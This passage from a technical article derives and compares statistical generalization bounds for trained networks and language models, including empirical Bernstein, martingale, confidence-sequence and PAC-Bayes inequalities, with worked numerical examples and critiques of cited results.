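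average excess risk ≤ regret/m + (4L/√ν) √(regret × log(1/δ))/m + max(16L²/ν, 6B) log(1/δ)/m.

For strongly convex losses, some algorithms have regret at most L²(1 + log m)/(2ν), so the whole bound is of order log(m)/m. Azuma's inequality would add a term of order 1/√m.

Suppose the learner estimates the mean of numbers between 0 and 1, and its loss is half the squared error. Then L = ν = 1 and B = 1/2. With a million numbers and a total failure probability of 0.05, Kakade and Tewari's bound is 0.00015, and Azuma's inequality gives 0.0012. With 10,000 numbers, both bounds are about 0.013, again because of the constants.

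Kakade and Tewari used the same theorem to settle an open question about Pegasos, an algorithm that trains support vector machines (a kind of linear classifier) on random subsets of the data. Earlier analysis had bounded its average error only in expectation, and they showed that the bound holds with high probability. The randomness here comes from the algorithm's choice of subsets, so the guarantee applies to the training objective and not to fresh data.

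The log m factor in the rate is partly an artefact of online-to-batch conversion. According to *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, Mourtada and Gaïffas proved in 2022 that this factor is not optimal for logistic regression. The convexity assumption is a larger obstacle for deep learning. The loss of a network with hidden layers is not convex in its weights, so weights far from the best ones need not have high risk, and the bound on the variance fails.

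### Comparison with a held-out test set

A bound from a held-out test set also has log(1/δ) as its only complexity term, and a small variance tightens it in the same way. For dependent data, *Hold-out estimates of prediction models for Markov processes* (2022) derives a bound that avoids the square root by multiplying the held-out error by a constant slightly above 1, as 1.43A + 2.85C does.

Suppose there are a million examples with losses between 0 and 1. Holding out a tenth of them gives a Hoeffding bound of 0.0039 on the gap of the final network, which is trained on the other 900,000. Recording losses throughout training gives a bound of 0.0012 and uses all the examples for training, but this bound is on the average gap of the networks produced during the run.

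Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999), in *Beating the Holdout*, proposed progressive validation. This procedure tests the learner on one held-out example, adds that example to the training set, and reruns the learner before testing on the next. The resulting error estimate is in many ways as good as the ordinary held-out estimate, but uses on average half as many examples for testing.

A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a researcher fixes k models in advance and tests all of them on n examples, a union bound gives an error of order √(log(k)/n) for the estimates. This bound does not cover models that the researcher designs after seeing earlier scores. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) discusses the Ladder, an algorithm that tracks only the best score so far and keeps its error to order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) under such adaptive choices. For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, these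 expressions are 0.026 and 0.12, ignoring constants. Losses recorded within one run avoid this problem because the protocol uses each example as a test only once. But a researcher who trains K times on the same data and keeps the run with the best record needs a log K term in the bound, and a larger correction if the results of each run influenced the next.

### Which network the guarantee covers

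The bound on r covers the average risk of all the earlier networks, but people deploy the final one. The recorded losses alone cannot show that the final network does as well as that average. For example, a learner could train normally and then set every weight to zero in its last update. Its record would be identical to that of a normal learner, so any bound computed only from the record would be the same for both, even though its final network is useless.

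The weakest conclusion is about a network picked uniformly at random from h₀, …, hₘ₋₁. Its expected risk is r, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that its risk is 2r or more is at most one half.

An average over the whole run includes the poor early networks. If the risk falls toward some floor like 1/√t, the average distance from the floor is about twice the final distance. Averaging over only the last half of the run reduces this to about 1.17 times the final distance, but makes the confidence term under Azuma's inequality √2 times larger. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile's main theorem covers every starting point with a union bound and uses the best one. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) similarly bounds the average risk of predictors from the later part of a sequence, each trained on a longer prefix of the data.

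When the loss is convex in the parameters, Kakade and Tewari can average the parameter vectors to get a single predictor. By Jensen's inequality, the averaged vector's risk is at most the average of the risks, so its excess risk is no larger than the bound. This argument fails for neural networks because their loss is not convex in the weights. For example, if a network with weights a and b outputs a × b × x and the correct output is x, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both predict perfectly, but their average, (0, 0), predicts zero for every input.

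Averaging the predictions instead of the weights is still valid, because the negative logarithm is a convex function of the probability. A language model that assigns each token the mean of its probabilities under h₀, …, hₘ₋₁ has risk at most r. The guarantee holds for any architecture, but computing one prediction requires running all m networks.

Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile also describe how to select one network without chance. For each network in the sequence, they compute its average loss on the data points that training had not yet reached, add a penalty that grows as fewer such points remain, and choose the lowest total. With high probability the risk of the selected network is at most

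A + a term of order (log² m)/m + √(A log(m)/m).

For the kernel methods originally considered, one pass through the data is enough to test every intermediate model on the examples it has not yet seen. For a large neural network, someone would have to save many checkpoints and run each on all the remaining data. The data not yet used for training serve as each checkpoint's held-out set, so only the final network has no data left for testing.

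A natural approach is to give more weight to checkpoints with lower recorded losses. In *Adaptive Weighted Averaging*, Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026) look for weightings that are never worse on average than a uniformly random choice. With two checkpoints, they test each on one example and choose the one that succeeds, flipping a coin if both succeed or both fail. If the checkpoints succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, a random choice succeeds 70 percent of the time and the checkpoint chosen by this rule succeeds 78 percent of the time. Their general strategy improves on random choice by at least the variance of the checkpoints' true scores.

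But the strategy needs independent test results. In a training run, the example used to score one network also shapes the next, so later scores can depend on earlier results. Bhaskara and colleagues construct a sequential case in which no rule always does at least as well as uniform choice and sometimes does better. Testing the finished checkpoints on fresh examples would restore independence, but those examples would have to be kept out of training.

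Some guarantees cover the last network of a run, such as one that Cutkosky proved in 2019 by changing the points at which the learner computes its gradients, but they also assume convexity. The recorded losses of a deep language model can have another use, because their sum is the length of a code for its training text. A guarantee for a deep network's final weights needs either fresh test data or an added term in the bound that accounts for choosing those weights after seeing the training set.

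## Replacing the unknown variance with a measured one

Freedman's inequality needs an upper bound on the variance of the losses, but that variance is unknown for a real network and real text. The training losses are known, and their spread is evidence about the variance. However, substituting the sample variance for the true variance gives a bound that fails with higher probability than stated.

Suppose a classifier errs on 2.1 percent of images and we test it on 100 random ones. It has a 12 percent chance of making no errors, in which case the sample variance is zero. If we substitute that for the true variance in Bernstein's inequality with δ = 0.05, only the range term remains, and the bound puts the error rate below 2.0 percent. The bound should fail at most 5 percent of the time, but here it fails at least 12 percent of the time, because a sample that misses the rare errors makes both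 the error rate and the variance look too small.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found the same problem in simulations of 100,000 observations, repeated 1,000 times. One method they tested puts the measured variance into a bound designed for normally distributed data. When the observations were 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the method's intervals were too narrow and missed the true mean too often.

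### Independent data

An empirical Bernstein bound uses a variance measured on the same data and adds enough to stay valid. Jean-Yves Audibert, Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári proved one in 2009, in a paper on algorithms that learn by trial which of several options pays best. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved another in the same year. For m independent losses between 0 and 1 with sample variance v̂, their bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

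gap ≤ √(2v̂ log(2/δ)/m) + 7 log(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)).

The odd-looking 7/3 comes from joining two inequalities, each with a failure probability of δ/2. Write ℓ = log(2/δ). Bennett's inequality, with the true variance v, gives

gap ≤ √(2vℓ/m) + ℓ/(3m).

A separate inequality limits how far the sample variance can fall short of the true one:

√v ≤ √v̂ + √(2ℓ/(m − 1)).

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives the term with v̂ and a remainder of at most 2ℓ/(m − 1). The first inequality already had a remainder with coefficient 1/3, so the total coefficient is 7/3.

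For the classifier with a 1 percent error rate on 10,000 images, Maurer and Pontil's bound is 0.0036 at δ = 0.05, compared with 0.012 from Hoeffding's inequality and 0.0026 from Bernstein's with the true variance. On the unlucky sample of 100 images with no errors, it is 0.087, well above 2.1 percent.

The inequality for the sample variance is the part that fails when the data depend on one another. According to Howard and colleagues, Maurer and Pontil prove it with a "self-bounding property", which concerns how much the sample variance can change when one data point changes and the others are held fixed. In a text, redrawing one token changes the distribution of every later token, so the others do not stay fixed. The sample variance is also the wrong quantity, because it measures spread around a single overall mean, while Freedman's inequality uses the spread of each loss around its own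 conditional mean. The overall mean is also unknown until the text ends, so it cannot be used in a proof that moves forward one token at a time.

### A centre fixed before the loss

We can avoid this problem by measuring each loss against a predictable centre Y, a guess made before seeing that loss. Y may depend on the network and on every earlier token, but not on the current token or any later one. One possible choice is the average of the earlier losses.

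Let X be the loss on one token and μ its conditional mean. Suppose X exceeds Y by less than Δ, and fix a number λ between 0 and 1/Δ. As the penalty for variation, use the function

q(a) = a − log(1 + a),

which is zero at a = 0, positive everywhere else, and close to a²/2 when a is small. The claim is that

exp(λ(μ − X) − q(λ(Y − X)))

has a conditional mean of at most 1. Writing out q, the terms λX in the exponent cancel and the logarithm undoes the exponential, so the expression equals

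exp(λ(μ − Y)) × (1 + λ(Y − X)).

Before the token appears, the first factor is a constant, even though nobody knows its value. The second factor is linear in X, so to find its conditional mean we only have to replace X by μ. The conditional mean of the whole expression is therefore

exp(λ(μ − Y)) × (1 + λ(Y − μ)).

Since 1 + z ≤ eᶻ for every z, the second factor is at most exp(λ(Y − μ)). This bound cancels the first factor, so the product is at most 1, whatever the variance of X.

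The rest follows Freedman's proof. Multiplying these expressions over the tokens of a text gives a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative, and Ville's inequality limits how large it can become. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ (1/λ) × (average of q(λ(Yᵢ − Xᵢ))) + C/λ.

Everything on the right-hand side can be computed from the training text. The union bound over networks applies as before and puts the code length into C. Each candidate network has its own centres, which depend only on earlier tokens when the network is held fixed. The bound therefore holds for the trained network, even though training used the whole text to choose it.

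When λ is small, the right-hand side is close to λs²/2 + C/λ, where s² is the average of (Xᵢ − Yᵢ)². This approximation is smallest at λ = √(2C/s²), where it equals √(2s²C). That is Freedman's variance term with s² in place of the unknown variance.

The proof does not require Y to be a good guess of μ. The conditional mean of the expression is exactly exp(−q(λ(Y − μ))), which is 1 when Y equals μ and smaller otherwise. A poor centre therefore makes the bound fail less often than δ allows, but it also makes the bound looser. The expected value of (X − Y)² is the conditional variance plus (Y − μ)², so if the conditional variance is 1 and every centre is off by 3 nats, s² is about 10 and the variance term is about three times as large as it would be with Y = μ. Azuma's inequality would use a variance of 25 for a range of 10 nats, so even this bad guess is useful. A centre that is too low also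 loosens the bound by increasing Δ, the most by which the loss can exceed the centre.

For a language model, one natural centre is the expected loss under the network's own predicted probabilities, which Finzi and colleagues use in their bound. In the two-token example, the crude network gives "rain" a probability of 0.8 whatever came first, so this centre is always 0.50 nats for the second token, while the true conditional means are 0.36 after "heavy" and 0.92 after "light".

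| Centre for the second token | After "heavy" | After "light" | Expected squared distance of the loss from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional mean (unknown in practice) | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Long-run average of past second-token losses | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| The network's own expected loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Largest possible variance (Azuma) | – | – | 0.48 |

The expected loss computed from the network's own probabilities does slightly worse than a plain average here because this network ignores the context. If its probabilities were accurate, that expected loss would be 0.33 nats after "heavy" and 0.69 after "light", the true conditional means of its losses.

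### The same proof as a game

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, explain inequalities of this kind through gambling. A statistician plays a separate game for each possible value of the unknown mean, starting each with one unit of money. If the candidate value is the true mean, the game is fair or worse, and the statistician is unlikely to win much. If it is wrong, well-chosen bets make money. The statistician discards every candidate whose game reaches 1/δ units, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

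The simplest bet on losses multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(μ − X) at each token. The gambler wins when a loss is below its conditional mean, which is exactly when the training text makes the network look better than it is. The condition λ < 1/Δ prevents a single token from bankrupting the gambler.

This bet is hard to use in practice because the conditional mean μ changes from token to token. The final wealth therefore depends on millions of unknown numbers, and different sets of numbers with the same average give different wealth. The predictable centre Y fixes this. The gambler bets against Y, which is known, so the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y − X), and then by exp(λ(μ − Y)) to correct for the difference between Y and μ. If Y is above μ, the bet favours the gambler, but the correction removes slightly more than the expected gain. If Y is below μ, the bet is unfavourable, and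 the correction makes up slightly less than the expected loss.

The product of the handicaps over the text depends on the conditional means only through their sum, which is m times the tokenwise risk. We can therefore compute the gambler's final wealth exactly for any candidate value of the tokenwise risk. The values consistent with the bound are those for which the final wealth is below 1/δ.

### Who measured the variance first

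Finzi and colleagues say that their inequality, proved above, is to their knowledge the first for martingales with a variance term that "can be evaluated on the original data", but older work contradicts this.

Xiequan Fan, Ion Grama and Quansheng Liu supplied the main ingredient in *Exponential inequalities for martingales with applications*. Measure losses in units of Δ, so that Δ = 1, and let

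ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ.

Fan's inequality, as later authors call it, states that exp(λa − ψ(λ)a²) ≤ 1 + λa whenever a ≥ −1 and 0 ≤ λ < 1. Taking logarithms turns this into

q(λa) ≤ ψ(λ)a².

The inequality holds because q(z)/z² falls as z rises. The smallest value that z = λa can take is −λ, and q(−λ) = ψ(λ), so the ratio is at most ψ(λ)/λ². Fan, Grama and Liu applied the inequality with a equal to the martingale step itself, so their variance term still contains the unknown conditional means.

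Peel and colleagues' inequality of 2013, which estimates the conditional variance from the data, also came well before the language-model bound.

Howard and colleagues then combined Fan's inequality with the predictable centre. Their theorem concerns observations that stay in a known interval, and it allows any dependence between them and conditional means that drift. It limits the distance between the sample mean and the average conditional mean, using only the sum of the squared distances from the centres. With Δ = 1 and a fixed λ, it amounts to

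gap ≤ (ψ(λ)/λ) s² + C/λ.

The current version of the paper is dated 2026, but the preprint came out in 2018 and the *Annals of Statistics* published the article in 2021. In 2022, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas credited it with the "additional trick" of replacing the unknown mean by a predictable one in the variance term.

A language model's tokenwise risk is the average conditional mean of its losses, and prediction smoothing keeps those losses in an interval. The theorem therefore covers the case that Finzi and colleagues treat, and only needs a union bound over networks. They cite Maurer and Pontil's paper but not Howard's or Peel's. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) lists the language-model bound among the applications of empirical Bernstein bounds.

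For the same λ, the 2025 bound from Finzi and colleagues is at least as tight as the earlier one from Howard and colleagues on every dataset. The product exp(λ(μ − Y))(1 + λ(Y − X)) already appears in Howard and colleagues' proof, as the upper bound that Fan's inequality provides. Finzi and colleagues start from this product, so they keep q(λa) instead of replacing it with the larger ψ(λ)a².

How much tighter it is depends on where the variation comes from. The two penalties are equal when a loss is at the top of its range, and they differ most when losses stay near their centres. For the classifier with a 1 percent error rate, nearly all the variation comes from errors, which lie at the top of the range, and both forms give 0.0026 with 10,000 images and the best λ. Bernstein's inequality gives the same value with the true variance.

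A language model is the opposite case, because its losses have a wide range but mostly fall in a small part of it. Suppose a loss could exceed its centre by 10 nats, but half the losses lie one nat above their centres and half lie one nat below, so s² = 1. The table gives the limit on the gap in nats for the best λ in each case. The Freedman column assumes the variance is known to be 1 and uses the numerical solution, which is tighter than the rounded formula.

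| C | Azuma | Freedman, known variance | Howard: penalty ψ(λ)a² | Finzi: penalty q(λa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 2.24 | 0.72 | 1.26 | 1.05 |

In the first two rows, the newer penalty is smaller even than the one Freedman's inequality gives when the variance is known. Freedman's inequality must hold for every distribution with variance 1, including those whose variance comes entirely from a rare large loss, while q depends on the individual losses. If one token in a hundred exceeded its centre by 10 nats and the rest matched their centres exactly, s² would still be 1, and both measured bounds would give the numbers in Howard's column.

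In the last row, both measured bounds are worse than Freedman's. Their proof requires λ < 1/Δ, so C/λ is always more than ΔC, which is 1 nat here. Freedman's inequality allows any positive λ. The lower limit of ΔC matters a great deal for large networks, whose complexity is often near 0.1.

The order of the two inequalities reverses if we simplify them to a formula without λ. For Δ = 1, ψ(λ) is at most λ²/(2(1 − λ)), and minimizing over λ turns Howard's form into

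gap ≤ ΔC + √(2s²C).

Finzi and colleagues simplify their penalty using q(a) ≤ a²/(1 + a), where the right side is about twice q(a) when a is small. This gives ΔC + 2√(s²C), so their variance term is larger by a factor of √2. With C = 0.01 in the example above, the simplified older inequality gives 0.24, the simplified newer one gives 0.30, and the unsimplified newer one gives 0.15. The simplified formula is useful for seeing how the bound scales, but the unsimplified one is better for computing its value.

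### Why λ has to be fixed in advance

The table used the best λ for each case, which depends on s² and therefore on the data. Choosing λ after looking at the losses is the same mistake as choosing a network after looking at them. The inequality holds with probability 1 − δ for each λ separately, and picking the λ with the lowest bound favours those for which the inequality has failed.

As with Freedman's inequality, the simplest remedy is a grid of K values of λ fixed beforehand, which adds log K to log(1/δ).

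A coarse grid of λ values is enough. Since the bound is roughly λs²/2 + C/λ, a λ that is wrong by a factor c raises it by a factor of (c + 1/c)/2. If each grid value is twice the one before, some value is always within a factor of √2 of the best λ, which raises the bound by at most 6 percent. Ten such values cover a thousandfold range and add log 10, about 2.3 nats, to C. For a single network fixed in advance with δ = 0.05, this raises C from 3.0 to 5.3 nats and makes the bound about a third wider. For a network with an 18-kilobyte description, or 100,000 nats, the extra 2.3 nats have almost no effect.

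Finzi and colleagues use a finite grid in their main theorem. In an appendix, they also prove a version with an infinite grid modelled on floating-point numbers, in which smaller values of λ get smaller shares of δ. The penalty for using a grid then grows like log log m.

Another remedy is to average over λ. Suppose many gamblers split one unit of money, and each plays with a different λ. Their combined wealth is still a supermartingale that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies to it. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures, and Jean Ville, Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins all used forms of it. It needs no union bound, and the gamblers with a good λ come to hold most of the combined wealth. The limit on the sum is the value at which the combined wealth reaches 1/δ, and finding it often takes a numerical search.

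### Limits that hold at every sample size

Ville's inequality holds at all times at once, so statisticians can use it to build confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with probability 95 percent. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If an experimenter recomputes it after every observation and stops when the result looks good, the chance of a wrong conclusion rises well above 5 percent. Donald Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967, and companies now use them to test website changes on streams of visitors.

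Confidence sequences suit the losses that a learner records during training. If a researcher ends the run when the loss curve flattens, the sample size depends on the data. A confidence sequence for the average risk of the networks produced so far is still valid whenever the run ends.

With a single λ, the limit on the sum of the steps grows in proportion to the accumulated variation, so the limit on the average never shrinks to zero. A useful confidence sequence needs a curved limit that grows more slowly than the variation. For data whose fluctuations are no larger than those of a normal distribution, Howard and colleagues give the curve that comes from a normal mixture over λ. With a 5 percent failure probability, it allows deviations of 3.0 standard deviations at the sample size it is tuned for and 3.6 at a hundred times that size, compared with 2.7 for a Hoeffding-type interval at a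 single fixed sample size.

Howard and colleagues also use stitching. They divide the accumulated variation into epochs, each twice as long as the one before, choose a λ suited to each epoch, and give later epochs smaller shares of the failure probability. The resulting curve grows like √(T log log T), where T is the sum of the squared distances from the centres. Up to constants, no valid curve can grow more slowly. For losses between 0 and 1 and a total failure probability of 5 percent, they give the explicit limit

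(1.7 √(T(log log 2T + 3.8)) + 3.4 log log 2T + 13) / m,

with T replaced by 1 if it is smaller than that. It applies to deviations in both directions and to dependent data. They recommend the mixture in practice, because the slower growth of the stitched curve only pays off at sample sizes that few experiments reach.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid both the grid and the mixture by choosing a new λ before each observation, based on the variance of the earlier ones. This is valid for the same reason as a predictable centre. When they tune λ for a fixed sample size and the data are independent, the interval's width approaches that of Bernstein's interval with the true variance. Maurer and Pontil's 95 percent interval is 9 percent wider in the limit, because their proof divides the failure probability between two inequalities.

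But a changing λ gives some observations more weight than others, so the method bounds a weighted average of the conditional means. The weights would not matter if the conditional means were all equal, but for text they differ, so the weighted average is not the tokenwise risk. Chugg and Ramdas show this with observations that equal 1 with probability 0.8 for the first tenth of the run and 0.2 afterwards. Their interval and Howard's keep containing the average conditional mean as it falls, but Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's interval stops containing it.

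Chugg and Ramdas derive their own interval by swapping the roles of the two variables in Fan's inequality, which changes the penalty from ψ(λ)(X − Y)² to λ²ψ(|X − Y|). Because λ appears only as a square in the new penalty, mixing over a normal distribution for λ, truncated to [−1, 1], gives an explicit formula. In their experiments, the resulting intervals are narrower than Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's from about 500 to 1,000 observations onward, and narrower than Howard's stitched limit until about a million.

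The ranking changes if large losses are rare. The function ψ grows without limit as its argument approaches 1, so an error 0.99 above its centre contributes 3.6 under the exchanged penalty, compared with 0.49 for half the squared distance. The table compares half-widths of 95 percent intervals for a classifier's error rate after 10,000 images, with the centres set to the average error rate. Hoeffding's and Maurer and Pontil's intervals are for a sample size fixed in advance, and the other two hold at all sample sizes simultaneously.

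| Error rate | Hoeffding | Maurer and Pontil | Howard, stitched | Chugg and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.014 | 0.0040 | 0.0058 | 0.0085 |
| 50 percent | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

At an error rate of 50 percent, the variance is at its maximum, so measuring it only widens the interval. At 1 percent, every method that measures the variance gives a narrower interval than Hoeffding's, including the two that also allow for dependence and early stopping. At that rate, Chugg and Ramdas's interval is about 50 percent wider than Howard's.

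## Bounds for networks with random weights

A code assigns a finite length to any quantized network, but a prior that spreads its probability smoothly over real-valued weights gives each exact setting probability zero, so log 1/P(h) is infinite. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds, which date from the late 1990s, avoid this problem by bounding the average error of networks drawn from a distribution instead of the error of a single network.

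A researcher again fixes a prior P before seeing the data. Training then produces a second distribution, Q, often a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Each prediction uses a network drawn afresh from Q, and the bound limits the population risk averaged over Q. It does not guarantee anything about the single network at the centre of Q. Q can be any distribution that training produces and need not come from Bayes' rule.

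In place of a code length, the bound contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of log(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q,

where Q(h) and P(h) are probability densities if the weights are continuous. If P is discrete and Q puts all its probability on one network h, the divergence is log 1/P(h), the same price as before.

For a single weight, suppose P is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is normal with mean w and standard deviation σ. Then

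KL(Q‖P) = log(1/σ) + (σ² + w² − 1)/2.

For w = 1, this is 4.6 nats (6.6 bits) when σ = 0.01 and 0.8 nats when σ = 0.5. A weight adds few nats if large random changes to it barely affect the loss, just as a weight that tolerates coarse rounding can be stored in few bits.

### From one network to every distribution

For each network h fixed in advance, Freedman's proof gives a supermartingale that starts at 1,

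Mₖ(h) = exp(λSₖ(h) − g(λ)Wₖ(h)).

As in the method of mixtures, many gamblers split one unit of money, but now each uses a different network, and P sets their shares. Their combined wealth is the average of Mₖ(h) over P. Because P does not depend on the data, we can swap the order of this average and the conditional mean over the next token. The combined wealth is therefore still a supermartingale, and it stays below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

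That controls an average over P, and we want one over Q. The change-of-measure inequality connects the two. For any function f of the network and any Q,

Q-average of f ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(P-average of exp(f)).

The P-average of exp(f) equals the Q-average of exp(f − log(Q/P)). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the P-average of exp(f) is at least the Q-average of f minus KL(Q‖P).

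Setting f = λSₘ − g(λ)Wₘ and dividing by λm gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Q-average gap ≤ (g(λ)/λ) × (Q-average of v) + C/λ, with C = (KL(Q‖P) + log 1/δ)/m,

where v is again the average conditional variance. The combined wealth does not involve Q, so the bound holds for every Q at once, including one that training chose. Only the definition of C differs from the bound for a discrete code.

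*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the same steps work for any family of supermartingales with one member per network. Hoeffding's penalty, Freedman's and others each give a different PAC-Bayes bound, and many published bounds are special cases of this result.

Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2012) had already proved the version with Freedman's variance in *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits*. They assume that no step exceeds R in absolute value and that λ is at most 1/R, and they replace g(λ) with the simpler (e − 2)λ², about 0.72λ². For small λ, g(λ) is close to 0.5λ², so this widens the bound by about 20 percent. Their union bound over time, which Ville's inequality makes unnecessary, adds 2 log(m + 1) nats, or 28 for a million observations, but this hardly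 matters when the divergence is in the thousands.

Their application is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. To estimate each option's mean reward, the learner divides the observed reward by the probability of picking that option and records zero for the others. If every option has probability at least ε, a single estimate can be as large as 1/ε, but large values are rare, so the variance is of order 1/ε, while the squared range is of order 1/ε². After t rounds, an Azuma-type inequality limits the error to order 1/(ε√t). A Bernstein-type inequality limits it to order 1/√(εt), which is ten times smaller when ε = 0.01. The bound on the learner's total loss relative to the best option improves from order K^(1/2)t^(3/4) to order K^(1/3)t^(2/3), which is still worse than the √(Kt) that other methods achieve.

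Here the learner sets the probabilities itself, so it knows a ceiling on the variance, which is not the case for a network's losses.

### Doing without a range

Freedman's argument needs a limit on the steps as well as on the variance. Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses through Supermartingales*, remove the limit on the steps. They use a supermartingale that Bercu and Touati found, whose penalty combines the squared steps that occurred with their conditional variances. The resulting bound is

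Q-average gap ≤ (λ/2) × Q-average of (s² + v) + C/λ,

where s² is now the average of the squared steps Dᵢ². (They state it for deviations in both directions, which replaces log 1/δ with log 2/δ.) It holds for any λ > 0, for dependent data and for losses with no maximum. If s² is close to v, the penalty is twice Freedman's at small λ, which widens the bound by a factor of √2. Chugg and colleagues recover that factor with a sharper version, which replaces s² + v by s²/3 + 2v/3.

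The theorem assumes only that the variance is finite, but computing the bound requires a value for it. A sample can miss rare large losses, as with the classifier tested on 100 images, and no correction can account for them without a known maximum loss. For example, a loss that is 1,000 once in a million data points and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 1, but a sample of 100,000 points has a 90 percent chance of containing only zeros. An upper limit on the variance therefore has to come from outside knowledge, much as the older bounds require a known range. For independent data, Haddouche and Guedj replace the variance with the expected squared loss, which is just as unknown.

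### Taking the square out of the expectation

If the losses have a known maximum, we can replace the unknown variance with observed squares. Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, prove that for any quantity X with mean μ that never exceeds b, and any λ between 0 and 1/b,

the mean of exp(λ(μ − X) − ψ(λb)X²/b²) is at most 1,

where ψ(u) = −log(1 − u) − u, as in Howard and colleagues' bound. Bernstein's inequality has the expected value of X² in this position, hence "un-expected". The result follows from Fan's inequality. Their own addition is a proof that no smaller coefficient on X² works for every distribution.

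The choice of X matters more. They set X to the difference between the loss of h and the loss of a reference predictor on the same data point. They split the data in half, train one reference predictor on each half, and evaluate each one on the other half. This resembles the approach of Kakade and Tewari, who subtract the loss of the best parameters, but it uses predictors that one can train.

Suppose a tenth of the labels in a dataset are wrong. Even an excellent classifier then has an error rate of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09. A reference classifier trained on half the data is counted wrong on nearly the same examples. If the two classifiers disagree on 1 percent of the examples, the mean squared difference of their losses is 0.01. With C = 0.01, using this value for v instead of 0.09 reduces the variance term √(2vC) from 0.042 to 0.014.

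The bound must also cover the risk of the references. Each reference is tested on the half of the data it was not trained on, so this term depends on log 1/δ but not on a divergence. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it adds roughly 0.007. The approach helps when the divergence is large and training is stable, meaning that training on half the data gives nearly the same predictions as training on all of it. The proof needs independent data because it tests a reference trained on the second half on the first half, so it does not apply to text, where order matters.

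Mhammedi and colleagues also learn priors from the data, training one on each half. Their bound grows with the divergence of Q from both priors. Q tends to be much closer to these priors than to one fixed without data. The method is valid because each prior is applied only to losses on the other half.

Chugg and colleagues state a theorem for priors that change during a run, with an extra term of log((k + 1)(k + 2)) nats after k changes. As printed, it applies a new prior to all the losses so far, including those used to choose it. The birthday rules give a counterexample. If, just before the last student, the new prior puts all its probability on a rule that is right about every student seen, and Q equals the prior, the divergence is zero. For 10,000 students and δ = 0.05, the theorem would then limit the gap to less than 0.02, but the true gap is about a quarter or more. The theorem holds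 if each prior applies only to the losses that come after it.

### Can the general recipe be computed?

Finzi and colleagues mention the bounds of Chugg and colleagues and set them aside as "not fully empirical", and therefore unusable for language models. That is true of most of the variance-sensitive ones, which contain the conditional variance. But one of them puts the un-expected Bernstein inequality into the recipe, and for losses between 0 and H it gives

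Q-average gap ≤ (ψ(λH)/(λH²)) × (Q-average of the mean squared loss) + C/λ.

Every term on the right-hand side is observable. The data may depend on one another in any way, and λ can be chosen using a grid. If Q puts all its probability on one quantized network, the result bounds that network's tokenwise risk. Finzi and colleagues treat this case, but their objection does not hold for this bound.

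They could have objected that the bound is loose because it measures the spread of the losses around zero. It is Howard and colleagues' bound with every predictable centre set to zero. If a language model's losses have mean 2 and variance 1, their mean square is 5, five times the variance. However, the inequality behind the bound needs only an upper limit on X, so one can subtract a predictable centre from each loss before applying the same method.

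### When a measured variance helps

For losses between 0 and 1, many PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks use no variance at all and instead compare two error rates through the binary KL divergence,

kl(p̂‖p) = p̂ log(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)).

Let p̂ be the empirical risk and p the population risk, both averaged over Q. A bound that Andreas Maurer published in 2004, sharpening one by John Langford and Matthias Seeger, states that for m ≥ 8 independent data points, with probability at least 1 − δ,

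kl(p̂‖p) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ))/m.

A numerical search then finds the largest p that satisfies it.

When p̂ and p are close, kl(p̂‖p) is approximately (p − p̂)²/(2p(1 − p)). If kl(p̂‖p) is at most C, the gap p − p̂ is therefore at most about √(2p(1 − p)C). This is Freedman's variance term with the true variance, because a loss that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). Replacing kl(p̂‖p) with its lower bound 2(p − p̂)² removes the dependence on the variance and gives the Hoeffding-type bound √(C/2).

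The mean of a graded loss does not determine its variance. A loss with mean 0.2 could be 0.2 every time, with variance zero, or it could be 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, with variance 0.16. The binary KL bound uses only the mean, so it has to allow for the larger variance.

The table compares the limits on the gap in two invented cases, assuming independent data and the best λ. In the first, a classifier errs on 3 percent of examples, about the training error Mhammedi and colleagues quote for the randomized deep networks that Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy certified in 2017. In the second, log-losses can range from 0 to 12 nats, but half are 1 nat and half are 3 nats. The "squared losses" column uses the computable bound of Chugg and colleagues, and the last column uses the penalty of Finzi and colleagues with the mean loss as the centre.

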